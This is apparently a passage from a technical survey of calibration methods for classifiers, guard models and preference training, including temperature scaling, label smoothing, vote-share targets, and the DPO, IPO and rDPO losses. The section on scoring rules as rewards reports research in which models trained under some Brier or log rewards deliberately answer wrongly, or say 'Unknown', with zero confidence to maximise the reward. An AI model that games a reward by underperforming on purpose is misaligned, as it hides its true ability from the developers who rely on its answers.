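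A single temperature also can't separate cases that have the same logit. *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps* (Chidambaram and Ge, 2023) studies data in which some inputs can belong to either of two classes. It considers models that fit every training label by a wide margin and whose logits change little around each training example. Such a model is near-certain about an ambiguous input because it follows the labels that nearby training examples happened to get.

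"On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps" proves that scaling can fail when classes overlap, even if T is chosen using the true probabilities. With many classes, the result is no better than a random guess, because a high temperature spreads probability over all the classes instead of only the two that overlap. With two classes, an even split is right for the ambiguous inputs but wrong for the clear ones. A guard model that gives 0.9999 to both plain threats and borderline jokes has this problem, since any T leaves their scores equal.

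The experiments are less convincing than the proof. On two heavily overlapping classes, the log loss after temperature scaling was 4.30. A very large T brings every probability close to 0.5 and the log loss close to 0.69 on any yes-or-no data, so the fitting procedure seems to have stopped far short of the best temperature. Mixup, which trains a model on blends of two examples with blended labels, had a log loss of 0.82 on the same data.

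### Labels that people disagree about

Developers usually fit a temperature to the majority label, which discards any disagreement among annotators. A message that 60 of 100 people call harmful gets the same label, 1, as a message that all 100 call harmful. In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) compared temperatures fitted to majority labels with temperatures fitted to the full spread of human answers. He used photographs with about 51 annotations each and sentence pairs with 100 judgements each on whether one sentence follows from the other.

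In all nine combinations of model and data set, the majority-label temperature was too low to match the human answers. A temperature that matched them better was about 1.3 times as high for images and 2.2 to 3.5 times as high for sentences. Using the majority-label temperature worsened the Brier score by at most 0.003 on images and by 0.045 to 0.134 on sentences. Isotonic regression had the same problem.

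The sentence pairs came from a collection of unusually ambiguous examples, whereas the majority-label temperature came from a separate validation set. Part of the larger gap may therefore be due to harder examples rather than the type of label. The models were also small, and on half of the sentence data they were right only 50% to 53% of the time. Still, a developer should decide what the probability is meant to predict, because a score of 0.99 can be a good estimate of the chance that most annotators would call a message harmful but a bad estimate of the share of annotators who would.

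### When the logits are missing

Temperature scaling can't recover logits lost to rounding. If a log contains a probability of exactly 1, the log-odds are infinite, and dividing them by T changes nothing. Clipping the probability makes the log-odds finite but doesn't recover the original value. With a limit of 1 − 10^(−7), every such case gets a logit of 16.1, and T = 2 turns that into a probability of 0.9997, which depends on the clipping limit rather than the model.

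The benefit of fitting to raw logits instead of log-probabilities depends on the data. Berta and colleagues found that fitting to log-probabilities was never significantly worse on their image data sets. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) argues that even the logits can be uninformative when language models answer science questions. Almost all the probability falls on one token, and no temperature would help because the differences between such large margins are mostly noise.

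If an API hides the probabilities but still computes them, a developer can fit a temperature without seeing them. *Evaluating and Recalibrating Probabilistic Classifiers from One-Bit Threshold Queries* (Plaud, Saillenfest and colleagues, 2026) uses a setting in some APIs that adds a chosen number to one token's logit. To test whether the probability of "yes" is at least t, the developer adds −ln(t/(1 − t)) to the logit of "yes". If the model always picks the likelier of the two answers, it then answers "yes" exactly when the original probability is at least t.

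They ask one such question per labelled example, with a random t, and combine the answers to estimate the log loss at any temperature. They then choose the temperature with the lowest estimate. With 1,024 labelled examples and four open models, this method achieved over 98% of the log-loss improvement from ordinary temperature scaling. Reconstructing each probability through repeated queries required five or six queries per example to match that result.

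The choice of thresholds matters most when a model is nearly certain of a wrong answer. Suppose the true answer is "yes" and the model gives it a probability of 0.0001. The loss is 9.2, and half of it comes from thresholds between 0.0001 and 0.01, but only about 1% of evenly spread thresholds fall in that range. Plaud and colleagues' variance formula gives a standard deviation of about 100 for an estimate of this loss from one threshold drawn uniformly at random.

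They therefore recommend drawing thresholds from a Beta(1/2, 1/2) distribution, which is densest near 0 and 1 and puts about 6% of thresholds below 0.01. In simulations with many confident errors, evenly spread thresholds made the fitted temperatures much worse, while Beta-distributed thresholds kept them close to temperatures fitted with full access to the probabilities.

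## Does label smoothing make near-certain outputs more reliable?

Label smoothing trains a classifier on targets such as 0.95 and 0.05 instead of 1 and 0, so training no longer pushes the logits towards infinity. It usually brings average confidence closer to accuracy, about as well as temperature scaling. But it shrinks the differences between clear cases and very clear ones, and in image classifiers it leaves more mistakes among the most confident predictions.

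### A finite best logit

Smoothing mixes each hard label with an even split over all K labels. At strength α, the correct label gets a target of 1 − α + α/K and every other label gets α/K. With two labels, the targets are 1 − α/2 and α/2. The gradient on the logit is still the probability minus the target, so for a positive example

dL/dz = p − (1 − α/2)

This is zero at a finite logit:

z* = ln((1 − α/2) / (α/2))

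For α = 0.1, the loss is lowest at a logit of 2.94, a probability of 0.95. Above that point the gradient is positive, so training lowers the logit even though the prediction is right. A correct prediction at 0.9999 has a loss of 0.46, the same as one at 0.65. The loss is lowest at a probability of 0.9999 or higher only if α is 0.0002 or less.

Suppose a monitor handles two kinds of message, one harmful 99% of the time and the other 99.99% of the time. With hard labels and enough data, it learns logits of 4.6 and 9.2. With smoothing, it learns a probability of (1 − α)q + α/2, where q is the true probability. For α = 0.1, the learned probabilities are 0.941 and 0.9499, which correspond to logits of 2.77 and 2.94. Smoothing therefore shrinks the gap between the logits from 4.6 to 0.17.

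In principle, the developer can undo the smoothing by calculating q = (p − α/2) / (1 − α). But the gap is now so small that slight errors in p greatly change the implied error rate. If the monitor returns 0.948 for the second kind of message instead of 0.9499, the formula gives an error rate of 1 in 450 instead of 1 in 10,000. Any output above 0.95 gives a probability above 1.

The limit also depends on which labels the smoothing covers. A developer who fine-tunes a guard model may smooth over its whole vocabulary instead of its two label tokens. With 256,000 tokens and α = 0.1, each wrong token has a target probability of about 0.0000004. When "unsafe" is the correct label, the loss is lowest when its logit is 14.7 above the logit of "safe". A softmax over those two tokens alone then still gives "unsafe" a probability of 0.9999996.

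### Better average calibration

The case for label smoothing as a calibration method goes back to *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (Müller, Kornblith and Hinton, 2019). The paper compared the expected calibration error (ECE) of models trained with label smoothing (α = 0.05 or 0.1) with that of models trained on hard labels, with and without temperature scaling.

| Task | Hard labels | Hard labels with temperature scaling | Label smoothing |
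|---|---|---|---|
| Small images, 100 classes | 15.0% | 2.1% | 2.4% |
| ImageNet photographs | 7.1% | 2.2% | 3.5% |
| English–German translation | 5.6% | 1.8% | 1.9% |

Temperature scaling did slightly better than label smoothing on all three tasks. The translation model trained with smoothing produced higher-scoring translations than the one trained with hard labels, but it had a worse log loss at every temperature Müller and colleagues tried.

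Smoothing has a similar effect on language models, which tend to become overconfident when developers fine-tune them to follow instructions. *Investigating the Multilingual Calibration Effects of Language Model Instruction-Tuning* (2026) found this in every language it tested. Huang, Lu and Zeng (2025), in *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing*, fine-tuned several models with and without smoothing at 0.1 and tested them on multiple-choice exam questions. On one fine-tuning data set, smoothing lowered ECE from 9.6% to 2.8% for Mistral-7B, from 5.0% to 1.2% for LLaMA3-8B and from 34.1% to 2.0% for Gemma2-2B. Accuracy changed by half a point at most. The benefit was much smaller for the 3-billion and 1-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA3. Huang and colleagues argue that a small model with a large vocabulary can't concentrate its probability as much, which leaves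 less overconfidence to remove.

These gains are all averages over every prediction. A classifier that is right about 95% of the time can have a low ECE when its confidence is capped at 0.95, even if its confidence scores no longer separate its safest predictions from the rest.

### More mistakes among the most confident predictions

Many systems act on a prediction only if its confidence is above a threshold, and send the rest to a person or a slower model. Researchers call this selective classification. It depends on how the predictions rank by confidence, which calibration measures mostly don't assess.

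Xia, Laurent and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification*, tested how smoothing affects that ranking. They trained two image classifiers, a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, on ImageNet, a dataset of photographs in 1,000 categories. They trained a third model to label every pixel in Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes. For each task, they kept the training recipe the same except for α, and left out common techniques that also alter the labels.

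Smoothing slightly lowered the error rate when the classifiers had to answer every case. But as the confidence threshold for accepting a prediction rose, a larger share of accepted predictions were wrong for the smoothed models than for the hard-label models, and stronger smoothing widened the gap. When at most 1% of the accepted predictions could be wrong, the smoothed ImageNet models could accept almost none. In one street scene, a smoothed model and a hard-label model both mistook part of a pavement for road, but only the smoothed one ranked that mistake among its most confident predictions.

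The damage was greater on unfamiliar images. Xia and colleagues mixed 40,000 ImageNet photographs with about 51,000 sketches of the same categories, and accepted the most confident 10% of predictions. The table gives the share of ResNet-50's accepted predictions that were wrong.

| α | Photographs | Sketches | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2% | 6.4% | 1.8% |
| 0.1 | 2.3% | 17.8% | 5.2% |
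| 0.2 | 3.3% | 24.1% | 8.5% |
| 0.3 | 3.8% | 27.4% | 10.0% |

For the vision transformer, the combined figure rose from 1.4% without smoothing to 6.0% at α = 0.3.

### Why smoothing disturbs the ranking

The gradients appear to be the cause. Suppose a monitor gives a message a high probability p of harm, and α is 0.1. If the monitor is right, the gradient is p − 1 with hard labels and p − 0.95 with smoothing, so smoothing adds a downward push of 0.05 to the logit. If the label is "harmless", the gradient is p with hard labels and p − 0.05 with smoothing, so smoothing weakens the correction and leaves the logit of a wrong prediction higher than hard labels would.

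For K labels, Xia and colleagues write the extra downward push on the top logit as

α(1 − P_error − 1/K)

where P_error is the true chance that the prediction is wrong. With 1,000 labels and α = 0.1, the push is 0.099 for a prediction with a 1% chance of error and 0.040 for one with a 60% chance. If both predictions start out with the same confidence, the more reliable one loses more of it.

A model that fitted the smoothed target (1 − α)q + α/K perfectly would still rank every case correctly, because the target rises with q. Xia and colleagues accept this, but argue that models fit some inputs much better than others. The results on the sketches support their argument, since the smoothed models did worst on the images least like their training data.

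Their argument concerns training examples, so they also checked the logits on new images. Among predictions with the same softmax confidence, mistakes by models trained with label smoothing had higher top logits than those models' correct answers. For models trained with hard labels, mistakes and correct answers had about the same top logits.

### Logit normalisation

That difference in the top logits makes a repair possible without retraining. Logit normalisation subtracts the average logit μ from every logit and then divides the largest by a measure of the overall size of all of them:

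score = (z_max − μ) / (Σ_k |z_k − μ|^n)^(1/n)

The developer picks the power n, usually from 1 to 8, on held-out data, then ranks predictions by this score instead of the softmax probability.

Suppose a classifier has ten labels. For one image, its two largest logits are 10 and 8, for another they are 14 and 12, and all its other logits are 0. The softmax gives the top label a probability of 0.88 in both cases, because the gap between the two largest logits is the same. With n = 5, logit normalisation gives the top label 0.956 for the first image and 0.937 for the second. In a smoothed model, the prediction with the higher top logit is more likely to be wrong, so it is better to rank the first image higher.

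In Xia and colleagues' tests, this brought the smoothed models close to the hard-label ones. It did little for the hard-label models, whose top logits carry no such extra information, and some confident mistakes in the street scenes remained.

Logit normalisation can't help a monitor with only two labels. After subtracting the average, the two logits are z/2 and −z/2, so dividing the larger one by their n-norm gives a score of 2^(−1/n) for every message. A developer could instead normalise a guard model's logits over its whole vocabulary, but Xia and colleagues did not test a guard model.

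### Evidence from text

Most of the evidence for this damage comes from images, but Xia and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to classify film reviews as positive or negative. The smoothed networks made fewer errors overall but more among their most confident predictions. Smoothing also made confidence worse at ranking correct predictions above errors on two tables of customer data, though the effect was weaker and there were too few errors to measure it well. All these tests used an α of 0.6, which gives targets of 0.7 and 0.3, so they are weak evidence about the 0.1 that most developers would choose.

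More recently, Kohli (2026) tested five strengths of label smoothing, from 0.05 to 0.5, in *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions*. Kohli fine-tuned DeBERTa, a small language model, on the collection of sentence pairs that Dogah used, with each pair labeled by 100 people. To see how well the classifier's uncertainty tracked disagreement among those people, Kohli measured the correlation between the entropy of its outputs and the entropy of their labels.

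The correlation was 0.49 with hard labels, 0.49 at α = 0.05 and 0.45 at α = 0.5, so only strong smoothing visibly lowered it, and only slightly. The correlation measures the ranking of ambiguous cases, not errors, so this doesn't contradict the image results. Smoothing also made calibration worse, because the hard-label classifier had little overconfidence to remove. Measured against the majority label, ECE was 3.6% with hard labels, 4.9% at α = 0.1 and 20.1% at α = 0.5.

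### Vote shares as targets

Uniform label smoothing softens the target by the same amount for a plain threat and a borderline joke. If several people have labelled each message, a developer can instead use the share of votes as the target. Training then moves the model's output towards 0.6 if six in ten people called the message harmful, and towards 1 if all of them did. *Distributions In, Distributions Out* (2025) argues that this should be the normal way to train wherever people disagree about labels.

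With vote shares, Kohli's correlation rose to 0.64. Kohli also split the sentence pairs into three groups by how much people disagreed, and measured the distance between the classifier's probabilities and the votes, where 0 is a perfect match. Vote shares gave a distance of 0.12 on the clearest pairs and 0.17 on the most disputed. Smoothing at 0.3 gave about 0.18 on every group. Smoothing at 0.5 gave 0.14 on the most disputed pairs, a closer match than vote shares, but 0.27 on the clearest.

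Other studies found smaller gains. In *Calibrate, Don't Retrain*, Bisharat, Skees and colleagues (2026) studied the severity of cyberbullying in Instagram comments, each labelled by five annotators, who all agreed on only 4.1% of them. Adjusting an existing model's probabilities after training gave most of the improvement in matching the annotators' votes, and retraining on vote shares added only a little. The researchers found the same on data sets about abuse and irony. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) trained classifiers to detect sexism in Arabic, using vote shares or individual annotators' labels. Overall agreement with the annotators changed reliably in only five of 16 comparisons.

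The number of annotators may explain part of the difference. In Kohli's experiments, ten annotators per item were enough for about nine tenths of the improvement in matching the votes, but learning which items divide people took 20 to 50. Five votes per comment may therefore be too few for a retrained model to learn which comments divide people.

Vote shares are also too coarse for probabilities very close to 0 or 1. Five votes give targets in steps of 0.2, and a hundred give steps of 0.01. No affordable panel would be large enough to distinguish a message that deserves 0.99 from one that deserves 0.9999, and a unanimous vote of five gives the same hard label as before.

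### Soft labels from a stronger classifier

A larger classifier can supply finer training targets than hard labels, at low cost. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) describe a probe that Anthropic trained to detect requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They replaced the hard labels in its training data with probabilities from a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Sonnet 4. They report similar performance with hard labels but give no figures.

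This result isn't very surprising if the larger classifier is near-certain about most conversations. A target of 0.9999 changes the gradient by only 0.0001 compared with a target of 1. The soft label would mainly affect training on conversations the larger classifier is unsure about, and limit the logit to 9.2 late in training.

A classifier probably shouldn't use label smoothing if a smaller one will be trained on its probabilities. Müller and colleagues trained a network to recognise handwritten digits and then trained a smaller one on its probabilities. Without smoothing, the larger network had an error rate of 0.67% and the smaller one 0.74%. With smoothing, the larger network's error rate fell to 0.59%, but the smaller one's rose to 0.91%.

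They explain that an ordinary network's small probabilities show which wrong answers each example resembles, and smoothing pushes these probabilities towards the same value. *Is Label Smoothing Truly Incompatible with Knowledge Distillation* (2021) replied that smoothing also moves similar classes further apart, which can make them easier to distinguish. With two labels there is only one wrong answer, so a soft label adds only the size of the logit, which smoothing at 0.1 pulls towards 2.94 for every training example.

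### Scoring rules as rewards

A language model can also state its confidence as a number along with its answer, and developers can train that number by reinforcement learning. The natural reward is a proper scoring rule, which gives the highest expected reward when the stated confidence c equals the true chance p of being right. Log loss and the Brier score are both suitable rewards once their signs are reversed.

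The Brier score has a serious flaw when it is the only reward. A model that honestly reports its probability p of being right expects a reward of −p(1 − p), which reaches its maximum of 0 when the model is certain to be right or certain to be wrong. A model can therefore earn a perfect reward by deliberately giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0.

Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, showed that this happens in practice. They trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5 model under various rewards. The table gives its accuracy on questions about a set of documents, some of which they had removed.

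| Reward if right | Reward if wrong | Accuracy, easy questions | Accuracy, hard questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 62.7% | 21.0% |
| −(1 − c)² | −c² | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 − (1 − c)² | −c² | 63.2% | 20.3% |
| 1 − 2(1 − c)² | −2c² | 53.0% | 9.6% |
| 1 + ln c | ln(1 − c) | 20.2% | 2.0% |
| c | c + ln(1 − c) | 61.1% | 19.2% |

Adding 1 for a correct answer solves the problem for the plain Brier score, because the expected reward becomes p², where p is the chance of a correct answer, and p² always rises with p. If the Brier term counts double, the expected reward is 2p² − p. This is negative when p is below one half, so the model does better by deliberately failing such questions. With log loss plus 1, the same happens on any question with less than a 65% chance of success. Some models trained this way answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

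The reward in the last row doesn't have this problem, and it penalizes confident mistakes much more heavily. Suppose a model assigns its answers a probability of 0.9999 but is right only 99% of the time. This overconfidence lowers the average reward per answer by 0.0001 under the Brier score plus 1, which is probably too little for training to correct, and by 0.036 under the reward in the last row.

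On one set of mathematics problems, both rewards produced well-calibrated models. These were almost as accurate as the model rewarded only for correct answers, which was the most overconfident. On a harder set, the reward in the last row cut accuracy on the easiest problems from 53% to 33%, while the Brier score plus 1 cut it only to 51%.

Log loss can also work with a smaller weight. When Tan and colleagues multiplied it by about 0.19 and added 1 for a correct answer, accuracy stayed close to normal. They suggest limiting stated confidence to between 0.005 and 0.995 to rule out deliberate failure, but a model under that limit could never report a chance of error below 1 in 200.

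### When uniform smoothing is justified

A target of 0.95 accurately reflects the chance that any given label is correct if 5% of the labels are wrong, the two labels are about equally frequent, and the errors are equally common in both directions and unrelated to the content. Developers sometimes smooth preference labels to account for labeling errors. *How Much Noise Can BERT Handle?* (2026) tested smoothing on noisy labels of sentence difficulty. A smoothing parameter (α) of 0.1 worked best, no smoothing left the model overconfident, and values of 0.15 or more made its predictions worse.

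Even then, smoothing mainly helps a model that would otherwise memorise individual labels. Across many similar messages, the wrong labels already keep the probability down to 0.95, and smoothing at α = 0.1 would lower it to 0.905.

Label errors are seldom spread evenly across a dataset. About half of the disputed labels in Hu's moderation items came from one benchmark, Aegis, so using the same smoothing parameter α for all the items would make it too small for Aegis and too large for the rest.

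The two labels are also not equally reliable when harms are rare. In the earlier example, with one harmful message in a thousand and 1% of labels wrong, the right target probabilities of harm would be about 0.09 for messages labelled "harmful" and 0.00001 for those labelled "harmless". Uniform smoothing would set them at 0.99 and 0.01.

A developer who knows the rate of wrong labels, ε, can account for it in the loss and leave the targets alone. If the monitor's probability of harm is p, the chance that the label says "harmful" is

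(1 − 2ε)p + ε

Cross-entropy then compares this number with the label. At ε = 0.05, the monitor can return 0.9999 for a clear case without a penalty, and a single wrong label adds at most 3.0 to the loss. However, as with squared error, the monitor is slow to correct a near-certain mistake.

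## How should a reward model learn from preferences that look certain?

Most pairs of responses in a preference data set have only one person's vote. If that vote went to response A, the estimated probability that people prefer A is 1, and the standard loss keeps falling however large the reward difference becomes. Some newer losses have their optimum at a finite difference, which limits the effect of a single vote. But in tests with many wrong labels, a correction with no finite optimum did best.

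### One vote per pair

Suppose 70% of annotators would prefer response A to response B, so the correct reward gap r_A − r_B is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. If the developer collects one vote and it goes to A, training pushes the gap towards infinity, because the Bradley–Terry loss on the pair falls from 0.36 at the correct gap to 0.007 at a gap of 5 and 0.0001 at 9.2. A gap of 9.2 implies that only one annotator in 10,000 would choose B. If the vote had gone to B, which had a 30% chance of happening, training would have pushed the gap towards minus infinity.

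Fitting the vote this closely makes the model worse at predicting other people's votes. Averaged over all annotators, the loss is 0.61 at the correct gap, 0.69 at a gap of 0 and 2.76 at 9.2, so a model that has learned nothing about the pair does much better than one that has memorised the vote. Five votes per pair would reduce the problem, but all five would still go to A 17% of the time.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward model training with public rankings of language models, which also use the Bradley–Terry model. One such ranking compared 130 models in 1.7 million votes, so each model appeared in more than 26,000 comparisons on average. In reward model training, each response typically appears in only one comparison, far too few to estimate a separate score for it.

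Reward models can still work because they compute scores from features that many responses share. If many similar pairs split 70 to 30, their gradients balance when the gap between scores is near its correct value. Sun and colleagues prove that a network of this kind approaches the true preference probabilities as the data grow, under certain smoothness conditions. But their measure of error caps the penalty for each confident mistake, because the average could otherwise be infinite. The proof therefore gives little assurance about probabilities very close to 0 or 1.

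They also argue that a reward model only needs to rank responses correctly, although the size of the gap between their scores also matters when developers train a policy.

### How DPO removes the brake

Developers usually train a policy to earn high rewards while staying close to a reference model, which is the model they started from. The policy π maximises

E[r(y)] − β KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where the KL divergence is the average of ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) over the policy's own responses, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The best policy has a simple form:

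π*(y) ∝ π_ref(y) e^(r(y)/β)

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses this formula to train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model. Solving for the reward gives r(y) = β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) plus a constant, and the constant cancels when two rewards are subtracted. The reward gap is therefore βh, where

h = ln(π(A)/π(B)) − ln(π_ref(A)/π_ref(B))

is the change in the log-odds between the two responses since the start of training. DPO puts this gap into the Bradley–Terry loss:

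L = −ln σ(βh)

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) showed in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that the penalty no longer constrains the policy when preferences are deterministic. If every vote on a pair goes to A, the loss is lowest when βh is infinite. For any finite β, h must then be infinite, so the policy gives B a probability of 0 however large β is. A response that appears once in the data and loses also gets a probability of 0.

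They trace the problem to the log-odds. When the Bradley–Terry model holds, both DPO and ordinary reward-based training maximise the average log-odds of being preferred. Raising a preference probability from 0.99 to 0.999 then improves the objective as much as raising it from 0.5 to 0.91.

They suggest that ordinary reward-based training suffers less in practice because developers regularise the reward model, which stops it from reaching the infinite reward gaps that the data imply. This underfitting keeps the penalty effective. DPO has no separate reward model to underfit, but stopping training early can still limit the damage.

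### A finite target

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues proposed identity preference optimisation (IPO), which maximises the average preference probability instead of its log-odds. A probability can't exceed 1, so making a near-certain preference even more certain gains very little, and the KL penalty can outweigh that gain.

In practice, IPO fits h to a fixed number by squared error. Each vote supplies two examples: A against B, a win with a target of 1/β, and B against A, a loss with a target of 0. Averaging the two squared errors gives, up to a constant,

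L = (h − 1/(2β))²

The table applies both methods to the pair for which 70% of annotators would prefer A. It shows A's share of the combined probability of A and B, assuming that the reference model gives them equal probability. The second column shows the best policy for the true reward gap of 0.85.

| β | True reward gap | DPO, one vote for A | IPO, one vote for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.9998 | 1 | 0.993 |
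| 1 | 0.70 | 1 | 0.62 |
| 10 | 0.52 | 1 | 0.51 |

IPO has a different objective, so it wouldn't match the second column even with unlimited votes. If 70% of many votes went to A, IPO's best h would be 0.2/β, compared with 0.5/β after a single vote for A. One vote therefore exaggerates the preference by a factor of 2.5 under IPO and without limit under DPO.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues checked the theory on a toy problem with three responses and one vote on each pair. The votes gave a consistent ranking. After 18,000 training steps, DPO had put almost all the probability on the top response at every β they tried. IPO stayed close to the reference model when β was large. The test didn't use a language model, so it confirms the mathematics but doesn't show how much the problem matters in ordinary training.

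IPO's fixed target has a drawback because it is the same for an arithmetic problem with one right answer as for a matter of taste. The target is always βh = 0.5, which the sigmoid turns into 0.62, so nobody should read the result as a preference probability.

IPO can also leave a pair in the wrong order. *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* (2024) proves that a policy with zero IPO loss still favours the losing response if the reference model favoured it by more than 1/(2β) in log-odds. At β = 0.1 the limit is 5, or odds of about 148 to 1. That is a small difference between whole responses, because a response's log-probability is a sum over all its tokens. Ten extra tokens in the winning response, each with a probability of 0.6, lower its log-probability by about 5.1.

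The responses used for comparison also affect what IPO learns. IPO scores a response by its average chance of beating the other responses in the data, so a mediocre response scores well if the others are bad. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* (2026) gives a formula for IPO's best policy in which the sampling of responses appears separately from the preferences and the reference model.

### The drift that IPO leaves uncontrolled

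DPO and IPO constrain only the ratio between the probabilities of two responses. Jiang, Huang and Wei (2023), in *Preference as Reward, Maximum Preference Optimization with Importance Sampling*, point out that multiplying π(A) and π(B) by the same number leaves h unchanged. The policy can therefore make both responses a thousand times less likely, and move the probability to responses nobody has compared, without increasing the loss.

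Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues describe this weakness in their appendix. Suppose there are three equally likely responses, the data compare only the first two, and β is 1. IPO fixes the ratio of the first to the second at 1.65. Probabilities of 0.415, 0.252 and 0.333 satisfy this, but so do 0.0017, 0.0010 and 0.9973.

Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned Mistral-7B, a small language model, on mathematics and then trained it on preferences about helpful and harmless conversation. Its accuracy on grade-school word problems fell from 64.8% to 58.9% with DPO and 58.5% with IPO. Their own method, which also trains on the original mathematics data during the preference stage, raised it to 67.1%. On harder competition problems, accuracy fell from 17.0% to 12.9% with DPO, 12.2% with IPO and 16.0% with their method. Some of their method's advantage may come from the extra mathematics training, but IPO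 didn't prevent the forgetting.

Another solution is to collect new pairs during training. In *Human Alignment of Large Language Models through Online Preference Optimisation*, Calandriello, Guo and colleagues (2024) sample both responses from the current policy and use a trained preference model to choose between them. If the policy drifts towards strange responses, those responses appear in the next batch and can be rejected. The preference model can also label many similar pairs, so a 70% preference produces a mixture of labels. This only helps if the preference model hasn't become near-certain from training on a single label per pair.

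### Smoothed and corrected labels

Conservative DPO (cDPO) applies label smoothing to preference pairs. It assumes that a share ε of votes went to the wrong response, and mixes the losses for both possible labels:

L = −(1 − ε) ln σ(βh) − ε ln σ(−βh)

This is lowest at βh = ln((1 − ε)/ε), or 2.2 for ε = 0.1. The same formula works for a reward model, with the reward gap in place of βh.

Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, object that cDPO is biased, because its average over randomly flipped labels differs from the DPO loss on the correct labels. Their robust DPO (rDPO) subtracts the loss for the opposite label:

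L = [−(1 − ε) ln σ(βh) + ε ln σ(−βh)] / (1 − 2ε)

On average, the rDPO loss equals the DPO loss on the correct labels. cDPO and rDPO have opposite effects on a near-certain pair. If p is σ(βh), the predicted chance that A is preferred, DPO pushes βh up with a strength of 1 − p. cDPO has a strength of 1 − p − ε, so it pushes βh down once p exceeds 1 − ε. rDPO has a strength of 1 − p + ε/(1 − 2ε), which never reaches zero. At ε = 0.1, rDPO still pushes βh up with a strength of about 0.125 when p is 0.9999.

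rDPO's correction therefore works only across many pairs. If one in ten similar pairs has a flipped label, the extra push on that pair offsets the extra push on the others. If a model memorises each vote separately, nothing offsets the push, and rDPO drives the model's gaps towards infinity faster than DPO does. Even when the pushes offset each other perfectly, rDPO only recovers the DPO loss on the correct labels, which has no finite optimum if one response always wins.

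A developer can estimate ε by collecting a second vote on a random sample of pairs. If a share ε of votes goes to the less popular response in every pair, two annotators disagree on 2ε(1 − ε) of pairs, so 18% disagreement suggests an ε of 0.1. A single ε would be too large for clear pairs and too small for close ones, such as the pair with a 70% preference, where two annotators have a 42% chance of disagreeing.

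Other methods treat pairs differently depending on how certain the preference is. *Geometric-Averaged Preference Optimization for Soft Preference Labels* (2024) keeps the gradient almost unchanged if the estimated preference probability is 0.95 and makes it small if the estimate is 0.55. *Lightweight Robust Direct Preference Optimization* (Kim, Verma and colleagues, 2025) penalises overconfidence when the preference signal is weak. Both methods need an estimate of the preference probability, so they would treat a single vote recorded as probability 1 as a strong signal.

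### Margins set by strength of preference

Annotators can also say how much better the winning response is. *HelpSteer2-Preference* (2024) compares two ways of using such ratings. With m = 1 for a slight preference and m = 3 for a strong one, and Δ for the reward gap, the losses are

margin: −ln σ(Δ − m)

scaled: −m ln σ(Δ)

Neither the standard loss nor the margin loss has a finite optimum when every annotator prefers the same response. The margin loss shifts the whole curve to the right, so the model needs a larger reward gap on every pair to reach the same loss. These larger gaps also distort the probabilities. If annotators split 70 to 30 and all call their preference slight, the margin loss is lowest at a gap of 1.43 even with unlimited votes, which the sigmoid converts to a probability of 0.81 instead of 0.70.

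The scaled loss gives the correct 0.7 in this case because it counts every vote equally. But if 70% slightly prefer A and 30% strongly prefer B, B wins the weighted vote 0.9 to 0.7. A developer may want this, but σ(Δ) then no longer predicts the share of people who prefer A.

"HelpSteer2-Preference" suggests that scaling also makes training more robust to annotation errors. Annotators make more mistakes when two responses are close in quality, and the scaled loss gives those pairs less weight.

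### A penalty that grows near certainty

Hong, Tang and Wang (2026), in *Bayesian Preference Learning for Test-Time Steerable Reward Models*, treat the preference probability itself as unknown. Their reward model reads a few example preferences in its prompt, then gives each response a utility and a confidence. The utility gap determines the expected preference probability, μ = σ(u_A − u_B). The two confidences determine τ, which measures how tightly a Beta distribution (a distribution over numbers from 0 to 1) concentrates around μ. The loss is

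L = −E[ln z] + λ_N KL(Beta(μτ, (1 − μ)τ) ‖ Beta(1, 1))

Here z is a preference probability drawn from the model's Beta distribution, and Beta(1, 1) is the uniform distribution. The weight λ_N equals λ/N, where N is the number of example preferences in the prompt. Hong and colleagues prove that the loss has a single lowest point:

μ* = (1 + 1/λ_N) / (2 + 1/λ_N)

At λ_N = 1, this gives 2/3, the standard Bayesian estimate after one vote for A and no other information. Hong and colleagues preferred λ = 0.1. With one example in the prompt, this in effect counts the vote ten times and gives 0.917. With 16 examples, it gives 0.994.

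As μ approaches 1, the penalty's downward push on the utility gap is about λ_N / (τ(1 − μ)), so each extra nine in μ makes it ten times stronger. The table compares this push with those of the other losses on a pair with one vote for A, taking ε = 0.1 and m = 3. A positive push widens the gap and a negative one narrows it. The Bayesian row uses one example in the prompt, λ = 0.1 and τ fixed at its best value of 12.

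| Loss | Gap with the lowest loss | Push at 0.5 | Push at 0.9 | Push at 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley–Terry or DPO | infinite | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.0001 |
| Margin | infinite | 0.95 | 0.69 | 0.002 |
| Scaled | infinite | 1.5 | 0.3 | 0.0003 |
| rDPO | infinite | 0.63 | 0.23 | 0.13 |
| cDPO | 2.2 | 0.4 | 0 | −0.1 |
| IPO, as (βh − 1/2)² | 0.5 | 1 | −3.4 | −17 |
| Bayesian | 2.4 | 0.54 | 0.03 | −83 |

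The absolute sizes depend partly on how each loss is scaled. But cDPO can never reduce a gap with a strength above ε, so it corrects an extreme gap slowly, while the Bayesian penalty corrects it quickly and could cause unstable steps if the gap became very large. For a given number of examples, the Bayesian optimum is the same for every pair, so in this respect the penalty works much like label smoothing.

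### Ordinal scores and uncertainty

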